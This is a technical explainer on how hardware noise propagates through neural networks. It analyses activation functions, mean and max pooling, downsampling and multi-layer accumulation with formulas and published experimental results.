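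One of their examples is short enough to work by hand. The cubic $f(x)=3x^2-2x^3$ resembles a sigmoid between 0 and 1, with slope 1.5 at $x=0.5$. Three orders describe it exactly, and for Gaussian noise of variance $v$ around that point the output variance is

$$2.25\,v - 18\,v^2 + 60\,v^3 .$$

The first term is the tangent rule. With $v=0.0002$, the other terms change the result by less than 0.2%. The tangent rule's result is 8% too high with $v=0.01$ and 38% too high with $v=0.04$. Computing the higher-order terms requires knowing the shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance, and noise that has passed through several nonlinear layers is no longer exactly Gaussian.

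In three trained networks that Semenova and colleagues examined, the first-order prediction of the signal-to-noise ratio at the output agreed well with simulation. One network classified digits, one classified clothing and one predicted a chaotic time series. All had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), with 200 sigmoid neurons in each. The sigmoid had a maximum slope of 1/4, so these networks are much easier than the steep case.

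Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, compared the tangent rule with a method that uses exact means and covariances, on 36 random networks at three levels of input noise. They scored each method by its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. With large noise, the tangent rule's median divergence was about 340 times larger than the exact method's. With small noise, the exact method had the lower divergence in all 32 cases where the tangent rule gave a finite result. Kuang and Lin attribute the difference at small noise to the shift in the mean, which the tangent rule omits. Most of their networks were designed to stress the methods, so the factor of 340 shouldn't be assumed to hold for a trained image classifier.

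*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) proves that for ReLU the tangent rule gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Both this and the seemingly opposite result above are correct, because they measure error differently. A neuron with $u=-\sigma$ outputs exactly zero in 84% of runs, and the tangent rule, which always predicts zero, is exactly right in those runs. However, the next layer sums many activations, and the mean and variance of that sum also depend on the less frequent nonzero values. The exact mean and variance are therefore better for predicting noise at the network's output.

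### Noise before or after the function

The slope of the activation function doesn't affect noise that enters after the function. Maksimov and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding noise before or after the sigmoid in the same trained networks. The networks were fully connected and classified MNIST digits. Some had one, two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, others had three hidden layers of 10 or 30 neurons each, and one had hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons. Accuracy without noise ranged from 87.6% for the smallest network to 97.5% for the largest. The researchers added uncorrelated noise, either additive or multiplicative, to one hidden layer at a time and averaged each accuracy over ten runs of the test set.

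In the network with one hidden layer, additive noise after the sigmoid did little harm up to an intensity of about 0.01, but accuracy fell to 31.6% at an intensity of 1. Multiplicative noise after the sigmoid began to matter only at about 0.1, and accuracy was 47.8% at an intensity of 1. Accuracy was substantially higher when either type of noise was applied before the sigmoid, and the improvement was larger for additive noise. For all the layer sizes, additive noise was more harmful than multiplicative noise after the sigmoid but less harmful before it.

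At an intensity of 0.01, the noise variance is 0.02. The readout weights of this network have an average uncorrelated gain of 29.7, so noise added after the sigmoid gives each score a variance of about 0.59. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which reduces the variance of noise added before it by a factor of at least 16 and leaves each score with a variance of at most 0.04. At high intensities, the sigmoid also limits the variance because its output stays between 0 and 1. The variance of that output can't exceed 1/4, whereas additive noise of intensity 1 after the sigmoid has a variance of 2.

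Additive and multiplicative noise differ in strength because multiplicative noise scales with the value it multiplies. After the sigmoid, that value is below 1, so multiplicative noise is always weaker than additive noise of the same intensity. Before the sigmoid, the value is the weighted sum, so multiplicative noise is stronger whenever the sum is larger than 1 in magnitude. In the one-layer network, the uncorrelated gain of the first weights is 52.8 and the mean squared pixel value in MNIST is about 0.11, which suggests typical sums of about $\sqrt{52.8 \times 0.11} \approx 2.4$.

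Two things limit how far this result applies to other networks. First, the sigmoid's small slope provides much of the protection. A ReLU neuron with a clearly positive sum has slope 1 and passes on all the noise added before the function, so a ReLU network gets this protection only from its inactive neurons. The hyperbolic tangent, which Maksimov and colleagues also describe as an efficient filter, has slope 1 at zero and reduces small noise only where it flattens out. Second, it is usually harder for hardware to keep noise down to a given intensity before the function than after it. Weighted sums usually cover a wider range than sigmoid activations, so a component with an error of 1% of its full range adds more absolute noise before the function.

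### Which devices add noise where

In hardware, noise before the activation function comes from whatever disturbs the weighted sum. In a crossbar, this includes noise in the column currents and in the circuits that read them. In the optical design of *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), detectors produce the weighted sum, and their shot noise enters before a ReLU. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), detectors also read the optical sums, and electronics apply the activation function.

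Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders (2023), in *Noise-Resilient Designs for Optical Neural Networks*, describe two sources of noise after the activation function. If an optical component applies the function, that component adds the noise. If a computer applies it digitally, the function is practically noiseless, but the modulator that turns the result back into light adds noise.

A real layer usually has both kinds, and Kosmella and colleagues include both in one model. They work out the variance for functions that only multiply by a constant. Putting the slope in place of that constant gives the small-noise rule for a whole layer with uncorrelated noise:

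$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \big[f'(u)\big]^2\big(G\,\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{before}}^2\big) + \sigma_{\text{after}}^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the uncorrelated gain and the three variances belong to the incoming activations, the weighted sum and the output. For the trained 3×3 filter, $G$ is 4.98. If all three variances are 0.002, a sigmoid at its steepest point gives a total of 0.0027, and nearly three quarters of it comes from noise after the function. An active ReLU neuron gives 0.0140, of which 0.0100 comes from the incoming activations. With the sigmoid, an engineer should therefore look first at the component that applies the function or sends on the result, and with ReLU at the noise arriving from the previous layer.

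## Carrying noise through pooling and other downsampling

A pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map with one number. Mean pooling is a weighted sum, so the rules for weighted layers apply to it directly. Max pooling needs its own formulas because noise can change which activation is largest. For both, the output noise depends on how much noise the activations in a block share.

### Mean pooling

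Mean pooling over $k$ activations acts like a neuron with $k$ weights of $1/k$. Its uncorrelated gain is $k \times 1/k^2 = 1/k$ and its correlated gain is $(k \times 1/k)^2 = 1$. A 2×2 mean pooling layer therefore cuts the variance of independent errors to a quarter and leaves a shared error unchanged. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) applies the same averaging to $m$ copies of a neuron, which divides the variance of its uncorrelated noise by $m$. Those copies all carry the same signal, but pooling averages different activations, so it can also average away some of the signal.

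The factor $1/k$ holds for noise that the hardware adds to the finished activations, after the convolution. Noise in the pixels is different, because neighbouring positions share input pixels and their errors covary. If every activation in the block has noise variance $v$, and the average correlation over all pairs in the block is $\bar\rho$, the pooled variance is

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho\,\big].$$

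Take the trained 3×3 filter with an uncorrelated gain of 4.98. A 2×2 block contains two horizontal pairs, two vertical pairs and two diagonal pairs, with covariances of −0.79, −1.94, 0.61 and −0.69 times the pixel noise variance (the last two are the two diagonals). Counting each pair twice, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{4(4.98) + 2\,\big[2(-0.79)+2(-1.94)+0.61-0.69\big]}{16} \approx 0.55 .$$

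So pooling reduces the variance ninefold rather than fourfold. For a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1, the variance before pooling is 9, and the covariances are 6 for horizontal and vertical pairs and 4 for diagonal pairs. The same calculation gives a variance of 100/16 = 6.25 after pooling, a reduction of less than a third.

The all-ones filter adds up nine pixels, which already does most of the averaging that pooling could do, and neighbouring activations have nearly the same error. The trained filter has positive and negative weights, so a pixel error that raises one activation often lowers the one below it, and these errors partly cancel in the average. Merging the convolution and the pooling into one 4×4 filter gives the same results without the need to compute covariances. For the all-ones filter, the merged weights are 0.25 in the corners, 0.5 along the edges and 1 in the middle,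 and their squares add up to 6.25.

The merged filter acts on signal and noise alike, so it also weakens any image detail that changes as fast as the noise does. Only the part of the signal that is similar across the block passes at full strength, so the ninefold reduction doesn't make the signal nine times clearer.

After pooling, neighbouring blocks still share some noise. With the trained filter, pixel noise gives horizontally neighbouring pooled activations a correlation of about −0.18 and vertically neighbouring ones about −0.15. Calculating the noise in the next layer therefore still requires the covariances, although there are a quarter as many activations to track.

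An activation function between the convolution and the pooling layer prevents the two from being merged and weakens the noise cancellation. If the four weighted sums in a block would all be zero without noise, ReLU weakens their average correlation from −0.19 to −0.12, and pooling then reduces the variance about sixfold. ReLU also shifts the mean up by 0.40 standard deviations, and pooling does not remove this shift.

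### The larger of two noisy activations

Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for the larger of two Gaussian quantities, which may differ in mean and variance and may be correlated. Let the two have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and covariance $c$. The calculation starts with the standard deviation of their difference, $a$, and the lead of the first over the second in units of $a$:

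$$a = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{a}.$$

The mean $m$ and variance of the larger one are then

$$m = \mu_1\Phi(\alpha)+\mu_2\Phi(-\alpha)+a\,\phi(\alpha),$$

$$\mathrm{Var} = (\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\Phi(\alpha)+(\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)\,\Phi(-\alpha)+(\mu_1+\mu_2)\,a\,\phi(\alpha)-m^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are again the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left. The final $-m^2$ is easy to lose. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, label the expression without it as the variance. For two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, that expression gives 1, while the true variance is 0.68.

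For two independent inputs with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas give:

| Lead of the larger input | Variance of the maximum | Rise of the mean above the larger input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.68\,\sigma^2$ | $0.56\,\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | $0.76\,\sigma^2$ | $0.20\,\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | $0.90\,\sigma^2$ | $0.05\,\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | $0.97\,\sigma^2$ | $0.01\,\sigma$ |

When one input leads by three standard deviations or more, max pooling almost always returns that input with its own noise, so the noise isn't averaged down. When the inputs are close, the variance falls, but the mean rises because the maximum tends to come from an input with a positive error.

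### Max pooling over a block of four

A 2×2 block has four inputs, but the exact formulas cover only two. The usual solution is to apply them repeatedly, treating each intermediate maximum as Gaussian. Brach and colleagues include one input at a time. Gast and Roth combine the inputs in horizontal pairs, then combine the two results. An earlier method sorted the inputs by their means first, but neither group found a consistent benefit from sorting.

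For four independent inputs with equal means, the exact variance is $0.49\,\sigma^2$ and the mean rises by $1.03\,\sigma$. The approximation gives the same rise in the mean to two decimal places, but it underestimates the variance by about 5%, giving $0.46\,\sigma^2$ when the inputs are combined in pairs and $0.47\,\sigma^2$ when taking them one at a time.

If the inputs are correlated, the calculation also needs the covariance between an intermediate maximum and each remaining input. For any remaining input $Z$, this covariance is $\Phi(\alpha)$ times the covariance of $Z$ with the first input plus $\Phi(-\alpha)$ times the covariance of $Z$ with the second. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) gives Clark's rule in terms of correlations. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies the method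 to legged contact on uneven ground. According to that paper, the rule is exact for a single maximum of jointly Gaussian quantities, and the only approximation is treating that maximum as Gaussian in the next step.

An error shared by all four activations in a block passes through max pooling unchanged, because adding the same number to every activation changes the maximum by that number. The table compares the cases for a 2×2 block, with variances given as multiples of the added noise's variance.

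| Noise | One activation before pooling | Mean pooling | Max pooling, four equal activations | Max pooling, one clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, added after the convolution | 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Shared by all activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent in the pixels, trained filter | 4.98 | 0.55 | about 2 | 4.98 |
| Independent in the pixels, all-ones filter | 9 | 6.25 | about 7 | 9 |

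In every row, mean pooling passes on no more variance than max pooling and adds no shift. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* that, for independent Gaussian noise, mean pooling is unbiased and divides the variance by $k$, while max pooling never lowers the mean. They also show that if the largest activation exceeds the next by $z$ standard deviations, the probability that noise changes which activation is largest is at most $(k-1)\,e^{-z^2/4}$. With four inputs and a gap of six standard deviations, this is below 0.04%, so we can treat max pooling as selecting a single activation.

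The rise in the mean matters most where a feature map is flat. Much of an MNIST image is blank, and a convolution without biases turns a blank patch into activations of exactly zero, so the four values in each 2×2 block there are equal. At a noise intensity of 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.045, and max pooling raises the output of each of these blocks by 0.046 on average.

Suppose 400 blocks are blank and a score's weights for them have a mean of 0.1 and a typical size of 1.2, which are plausible values for the readout layers described earlier. The lifts add 400 × 0.1 × 0.046 = 1.8 to the score, while the random error from those blocks has a standard deviation of only 0.75. Measuring the variance over repeated runs would not reveal this shift, because it is the same in every run. The shift changes the decision only if it differs between the scores.

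When ReLU comes before max pooling, the inputs to the pooling layer are no longer Gaussian. But the two operations can be swapped without changing the result, because the largest of several ReLU outputs equals ReLU applied to the largest weighted sum. The engineer can therefore apply Clark's formulas to the weighted sums and then the ReLU formulas to the maximum, if the hardware adds no noise between ReLU and pooling.

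### Downsampling without averaging

Many networks shrink their feature maps with a strided convolution, which moves the filter two positions at a time instead of one. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) describes this as an ordinary convolution followed by downsampling, which keeps only every second row and column. Discarding activations doesn't change the noise in those that remain, so with the trained filter the noise variance in each is still 4.98 times that of the pixel noise, whatever the stride.

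When downsampling discards activations, later layers have fewer values over which to average out noise. Suppose the next neuron averages a whole feature map of $N$ activations with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average has noise variance $\sigma^2/N$, whether or not the map is mean-pooled first. If the network first keeps only every second row and column, the neuron averages $N/4$ values and the noise variance is $4\sigma^2/N$.

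Discarding samples also causes aliasing, in which fast variation in the original turns into slow variation that was never there. For example, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 from one column to the next becomes a constant +1 if the network keeps only the odd columns. Independent noise can vary sharply from one position to the next, so part of it reappears as what looks like coarse image structure. Anti-aliased downsampling smooths the map before discarding samples.

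Mean pooling is a simple version of this smoothing. A wider filter removes more of the independent noise. Weights of 1, 2, 1 in each direction, divided by their sum, leave 14% of the variance, compared with 25% for 2×2 mean pooling. However, the wider filters overlap, so neighbouring outputs share noise, and a later neuron that averages the whole map gets the same variance, $\sigma^2/N$, with either filter. The wider filter helps only a later neuron that depends on a few positions or on differences between them.

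Wavelet downsampling splits a feature map into a coarse version and several maps of fine detail. In *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2020) replaced max pooling, mean pooling and the stride in strided convolutions with wavelet downsampling that keeps only the coarse version. With the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, this raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.76% to 71.47%.

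The Haar filter multiplies each of the four activations in a block by 1/2 and adds them, so its output is twice the mean. Its uncorrelated gain is 1, but it also doubles the signal, so the noise relative to the signal is the same as with mean pooling. Comparing two downsampling methods by variance alone is misleading if they scale the signal differently.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, removed aliasing completely by deleting the high-frequency components of each feature map. An 18-layer network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 76.9% to 78.7%, and its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93%. The corruptions included weather and lighting as well as noise, so the gain can't be attributed to better handling of noise alone.

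### Tests on noisy photographs

In the most direct recent comparison, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on five sets of photographs and tested it on images with added Gaussian noise. The original network has one max pooling layer near the input. They also trained versions that replaced this layer with mean pooling, and versions that instead kept one fixed activation from each block. In an anti-aliased version, every downsampling layer uses mean pooling. The table shows the average test accuracy on noisy images, in per cent.

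| Photographs | Max pooling | One fixed activation | Mean pooling | Mean pooling in every downsampling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 | 42.3 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 27.5 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 50.3 |

Mean pooling was best or close to best on all five datasets, although its lead over max pooling on the bird dataset was smaller than the spread between repeated training runs. Using it in every downsampling layer changed little, and accuracy fell slightly on three datasets. Kim and colleagues conclude that the pooling layer near the input provides most of the benefit.

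Clean accuracy doesn't explain these gains. In a variant called ResNet-50-D, mean pooling gave test accuracy on clean images between 1.6 points lower and 1.1 points higher than max pooling did. On noisy images, mean pooling gave higher accuracy on all five sets, by 0.5 to 13.3 points.

The comparison between strided convolution and mean pooling deeper in the network is weaker evidence. Two ResNet types that use mean pooling for downsampling did better on noisy images than two types that use strided convolution. But the two strided types differed greatly (26.1% and 5.5% on aircraft). Some other feature of their design must cause that difference, and it could also explain part of the gap between strided convolution and mean pooling.

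Kim and colleagues added noise to the images, so it passed through a convolution before reaching the pooling layer. Their theorem assumes that the noise is independent at the pooling layer, so the fourfold reduction it predicts may not apply to their experiment. Their results are most relevant to devices with a noisy sensor or first layer. Pooling does not reduce noise that the hardware adds after the pooling layer.

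### The two Saratov experiments

Two studies tested pooling by adding hardware-like noise to the convolutional activations of the example network, before a 2×2 pooling layer. Kolesnikov and Semenova measured the variance of the output scores at a noise intensity of 0.001. In the other study, Semenova measured how many test images the network classified correctly as the intensity rose, averaged over 100 repetitions.

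| Noise in the activations | Effect on output variance (Kolesnikov and Semenova) | Effect on accuracy (Semenova) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated additive | Lower with both kinds of pooling | Higher with mean pooling, inconsistent with max pooling |
| Correlated additive | Lower with both kinds of pooling | Higher with both kinds of pooling |
| Uncorrelated multiplicative | Lower with mean pooling, much higher with max than with mean pooling | Unchanged with mean pooling; with max pooling, higher at low intensities and lower above about 0.1 |
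| Correlated multiplicative | Lower with mean pooling, higher with max pooling | Unchanged with mean pooling, higher with max pooling |

The studies disagree most about correlated multiplicative noise. Kolesnikov and Semenova found a significant improvement only with mean pooling and advise against max pooling under any multiplicative noise, whereas Semenova found one only with max pooling.

This noise multiplies every score by the same random factor, $1+\sqrt{2D}\,\xi$, which explains both results. As long as the factor is positive, the noise doesn't change which activation is largest in each block or the order of the scores, so the decision stays the same. But the variance of a score grows with the square of the score, so max pooling increases the variance by producing larger scores.

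The noise can change the network's decision only when the factor is negative. This practically never happens at an intensity of 0.001, but it happens in about 1.3% of runs at 0.1 and about 24% at 1, with or without pooling. Consistent with this, Semenova found that accuracy fell at about the same rate in all the networks. The max-pooling network was more accurate from the start, as in Kolesnikov and Semenova's networks (96.65% without noise, against 92.66% with mean pooling). Max pooling therefore does better under this noise because it gives a better classifier, not because it suppresses noise better. Kolesnikov and Semenova's advice against max pooling is wrong for correlated multiplicative noise when the network only has to pick a class. It would be right for a network whose output values themselves matter, such as one that predicts a temperature.

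For uncorrelated additive noise, Kolesnikov and Semenova report a much lower output variance with max pooling than without pooling. Semenova writes in the abstract and conclusion that both kinds of pooling substantially raise accuracy under additive noise, but is more cautious in the results section. The accuracy curve for max pooling lies above the one for no pooling in the plotted example, but the curves sometimes cross, and Semenova concludes there that max pooling doesn't count as a way to reduce this noise.

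The cautious version fits the formulas better. Max pooling halves the variance at best, and doesn't reduce it at all in blocks where one activation is clearly the largest. It also shifts the mean, which lowers accuracy but doesn't appear in a plot of variance. The shift is small at the intensity of 0.001 that Kolesnikov and Semenova measured. Semenova's test went to much higher intensities, where the noise is larger than many of the differences between neighbouring activations, so most blocks behave as if their activations were tied. Because the max-pooling network has higher clean accuracy, it can stay ahead at low intensities even if its accuracy falls faster.

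The studies also differ on mean pooling under multiplicative noise, where the variance fell but the accuracy did not improve. Under correlated multiplicative noise, accuracy did not improve because the order of the scores doesn't depend on their variance, as noted above. Under uncorrelated multiplicative noise, it did not improve possibly because the gaps between the scores shrank along with the noise, but neither study reports them.

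### What pooling does and what training does

Comparing a network with pooling to one without it mixes two effects. The pooling layer directly changes the noise passing through it. Pooling also has an indirect effect, because a network trained with pooling learns different readout weights, which set the gain.

Suppose a network without pooling has learned weights of 1.5, −1, 0.5 and −0.2 for the four activations in one block. The uncorrelated gain is the sum of the squared weights, 3.54, and the correlated gain is the square of their sum, 0.64. Mean pooling without an activation function gives the block a single weight $W$, which acts like four equal weights of $W/4$. To respond in the same way to a uniform block, the network needs $W = 0.8$, or four weights of 0.2. The uncorrelated gain is then 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and the correlated gain is still 0.64. Making the weights equal removes the large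 weights of opposite sign that amplify independent noise. It also prevents the network from responding to differences within the block, but on MNIST the mean-pooling network was still slightly more accurate than the two networks without pooling.

Kolesnikov and Semenova separated the two effects by predicting the output variance of each pooled network from its own readout weights, as if the noise had reached the readout layer without pooling. The direct effect is the gap between this prediction and the simulated variance. For uncorrelated noise, the simulated variance with mean pooling was far below the prediction, as expected from the factor of 1/4. For correlated noise, the prediction matched the simulation for both kinds of pooling, so the direct effect was zero.

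Even so, the pooled networks had much lower output variance under correlated additive noise than the networks without pooling. That reduction must come entirely from the readout weights, as must the gain in accuracy that Semenova found for this noise and reports seeing many times in different trained networks. It is less clear how the weights produce these improvements. Pooling cuts the number of weights per score from 3,380 to 845, which would reduce the correlated gain 16-fold if the mean weight stayed the same. But Kolesnikov and Semenova tabulated the weights only for the networks without pooling, and training does little to constrain the mean weight.

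The readout weights in a trained network are fixed, so an engineer can rely only on the direct effect. Replacing max pooling with mean pooling would give those weights a different signal from the one they were trained on, so the engineer would have to retrain the network and recalculate its gains from the new weights.

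## Adding up the noise over depth and width

The rules so far describe how noise passes through one layer at a time. A noisy device adds fresh noise in every layer, so the variance of a class score combines contributions that have passed through different numbers of later layers. If the noise is small, one formula gives all of these contributions. A simpler version needs only a few numbers per layer, but it relies on an assumption that can be badly wrong.

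### The gradient formula

Suppose noise shifts activation $i$ of layer $l$, written $y_{l,i}$, by a small error. The derivative $\partial s/\partial y_{l,i}$ is the change in a score $s$ per unit change in that activation, so the score shifts by the error times the derivative. If all the errors are independent and each error in layer $l$ has variance $\sigma_l^2$, the scaling and addition rules give

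$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \sum_l \sigma_l^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_{l,i}}\right)^2 .$$

The inner sum is the squared length of one layer's gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the score with respect to that layer's activations. In the earlier example, where three layers each add noise of variance 0.002, the squared lengths are 0.75, 3 and 1, and the total variance is again 0.0095.

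Training software already computes these derivatives by backpropagation, which works back from the score one layer at a time. A single backward pass gives the score's derivative with respect to every activation in the network, and takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network. Ten digit scores need ten passes per image. The slopes of the activation functions differ from image to image, so the engineer should repeat the calculation for a sample of images.

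The formula works the same way in a convolutional network. In the example network's convolutional layer, the inner sum has 3,380 terms, one for each position of each feature map. The formula needs no covariance matrix to account for shared pixels. An error in one pixel changes up to nine positions of a feature map, and the backward pass adds their signed effects on the score before the sum is squared. If the score is the sum of two vertically neighbouring activations of the trained 3×3 filter, the squared gradient with respect to the pixels is 6.08, the true gain found earlier.

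Other kinds of noise change the inner sum. For correlated noise, it becomes the square of the sum of the layer's derivatives. For uncorrelated multiplicative noise, each derivative is multiplied by its activation before squaring, and $2D$ replaces $\sigma_l^2$. For noise that enters before the activation function, the derivative with respect to the weighted sum replaces the one with respect to the activation.

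In *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) average the squared gradient over layers and images as part of a measure meant to predict how well a trained network classifies new images.

The gradient formula treats the whole network as linear, which is accurate only for small noise. Wright and colleagues also compared their covariance method with the older linear approximation on ReLU convolutional networks with random weights. The inputs had a typical size of 1 and noise with a variance of up to 1. The simulated output variance was on average 22% higher than the linear approximation predicted in four-layer networks and 18% higher in eight-layer networks, but within 1% of the covariance method's prediction in both. The gradient formula should make errors of a similar size when the noise is that strong.

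Adding up the layers also assumes that the noise from one layer doesn't change how much noise the next layer adds. *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) supports this for rounding errors in the weights, which behave much like noise, by showing that the effect of rounding every layer at once equals the sum of the effects of rounding each layer separately. The assumption fails for strong noise that scales with the signal, because the signal reaching each layer already contains earlier errors. According to *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026), uncorrected rounding error grows over $L$ layers as $(1+\nu)^L - 1$, where $\nu$ is the rounding noise of one layer. With $\nu = 0.001$ and 20 layers this is 0.0202, close to the plain sum of 0.02. With $\nu = 0.05$ it is 1.65, well above the plain sum of 1.

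### A cheaper recursion

An engineer who doesn't want to run backward passes can carry a single variance forward from layer to layer. Let $V_l$ be the noise variance of a typical activation in layer $l$. Then

$$V_l \approx G_l\,\overline{f'^2}\,V_{l-1} + \sigma_l^2 ,$$

where $G_l$ is the layer's average uncorrelated gain, $\overline{f'^2}$ is the average squared slope of its activation function and $\sigma_l^2$ is the new noise. At the end, the gain of the readout layer turns the last $V_l$ into the variance of a score.

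Semenova and colleagues (2021) use a recursion of this type, with extra terms for correlated and multiplicative noise. Their prediction needs only the input data and weight statistics, not the hardware network's exact weights. They suggest taking the statistics from a similar network trained in software, since these are likely to be close to those of the hardware network.

The recursion assumes that noise is independent across the neurons in a layer. This holds for noise added in that layer, but not for noise from earlier layers, because one noisy neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer. Suppose a neuron with noise variance 0.002 feeds two active ReLU neurons, each with a weight of 1, and the next neuron adds their outputs. The error enters the sum twice, so the noise variance of the sum is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008. The recursion squares each weight separately and gives 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. If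 the next neuron subtracts one output from the other, the error cancels, but the recursion still gives 0.004. The gradient formula is correct in both cases, because the derivative with respect to the noisy neuron is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

In a large layer whose weights have mixed signs, many of these mistakes average out. That may be why the recursion worked well in the three trained networks with two hidden layers described earlier. However, a trained network isn't random, and two hidden layers are too few to show how the mistakes build up with depth.

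### When the noise stops growing

Semenova and colleagues simulated networks in which every weight into a neuron was $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, so each neuron averaged the previous layer. The correlated gain applies because all the neurons in a layer then receive the same error from earlier layers. This gain is 1, as for mean pooling, so the variance of the inherited noise is multiplied only by the squared slope from one layer to the next. The layer's own independent noise hardly matters, since averaging over 200 neurons divides its variance by 200.

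The sigmoid's steepest slope is again $\alpha/2$, so $\alpha = 2$ is the threshold. In the 12-layer simulations, the variance stayed nearly constant at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 3$ it grew quickly through the first layers, then more slowly as it approached a limit. Semenova and colleagues found such a limit for every $\alpha$ above 2 that they tried. With a larger $\alpha$, the limit was higher and the variance reached it in fewer layers.

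With equal weights, each layer applies the same sigmoid to the previous layer's output, so the limit can be calculated from the values that the sigmoid leaves unchanged. One of these is 0.5. If the slope there is above 1, any small deviation from 0.5 grows until the output settles at one of two other unchanged values, $0.5 \pm \sqrt{1/4 - 1/\alpha^2}$. For $\alpha = 3$ these are about 0.13 and 0.87. A signal that starts at 0.5 ends up near one or the other, depending on the sign of the early noise, and the variance over many runs approaches $1/4 - 1/\alpha^2$, or 0.14. For $\alpha = 4$ it approaches 0.19. These values agree with the trend in the simulations. The threshold is at $\alpha = 2$ because the two outer values merge with 0.5 there.

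Semenova and colleagues conclude that noise accumulation is generally bounded, and that extra layers don't worsen the signal-to-noise ratio beyond the limit. That is correct, but the limit on the noise can be too high to be useful in practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.14 means a standard deviation of 0.37, so for a signal near the midpoint the output depends almost entirely on the noise.

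They also conclude that an activation function with a slope below 1 fully stops noise from accumulating. This holds for equal weights, where the gain is 1. In a trained network, each layer multiplies the variance from the previous layer by $G_l\,\overline{f'^2}$, so accumulation depends on both the gain and the slope. The standard sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so under the recursion noise can't build up as long as the gain stays below 16. For ReLU with half the neurons active, the average squared slope is 0.5, so the gain must stay below 2.

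### Noise in different layers of a trained network

In the tests by Maksimov and colleagues described earlier, networks with two and with three hidden layers lost more accuracy when noise was added after the sigmoid in an earlier layer than when the same noise was added in a later one. This held when the layers were made wider or narrower, but wider networks tolerated more noise.

They attribute the order to the gains of the later weight matrices, which are all above 1, so each further matrix increases the variance. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the gains after the first hidden layer are 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8. In the network with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons, they are 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8. In the smaller network, the product of the gains is 5,379 for noise in the first hidden layer and 24 for noise in the third.

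This explanation leaves out the sigmoids. Noise from the first hidden layer passes through two of them on its way to the output, and each multiplies the variance by at most 1/16. Noise from the second layer passes through one, and noise from the third passes through none. The table applies the recursion to the published gains, assuming every sigmoid has its steepest possible slope. Maksimov and colleagues did not make this calculation.

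| Hidden layer with the noise | 20-20-20: gains still to come | 20-20-20: output variance per unit of noise variance | 350-250-200: gains still to come | 350-250-200: output variance per unit of noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.3, 17.0, 23.8 | 21 | 8.9, 5.1, 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Second | 17.0, 23.8 | 25 | 5.1, 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Third | 23.8 | 24 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

In the small network, the three layers are nearly equal. In the large one, noise in the third hidden layer should do by far the most damage, but the experiment found the opposite. In practice, most neurons have slopes below 1/4, which lowers the first two rows and leaves the third unchanged, making the disagreement worse. The network with two hidden layers comes closest to the published explanation, with 30.5 for the first layer and 28.3 for the second, but only if every sigmoid operates at its steepest point.

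Another result from the same study suggests that the gains don't determine the order of the layers. When Maksimov and colleagues added the noise before the sigmoid instead of after it in the 20-20-20 network, the order changed, although the weights were the same. They attribute this to the sigmoid's nonlinearity. But noise added after the sigmoid also passes through the sigmoids of later layers, so the nonlinearity matters there too.

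Correlation between neurons is one possible reason for the observed order. An error in the first hidden layer reaches every neuron of the second, and the recursion leaves out the covariance this creates. Training tends to produce weights that respond strongly to the previous layer's usual output patterns, so errors that resemble these patterns could be amplified much more than the recursion predicts. Computing the gradients of the same networks would show whether this happens, but the study didn't do this.

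A second possible reason is that strong early noise also weakens the signal. In the 20-20-20 network, noise of intensity 0.1 in the first hidden layer gives the second layer's sums a variance of 0.2 × 13.3 = 2.7. By the approximate formula for the sigmoid's mean given earlier, this has the same effect on the mean as dividing the sum by 1.4. At an intensity of 1, the divisor is 3.3. Noise in the third hidden layer enters the linear readout directly, so it doesn't weaken the signal. This difference would produce the observed order at high intensities, but the explanation is also untested.

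### What width does

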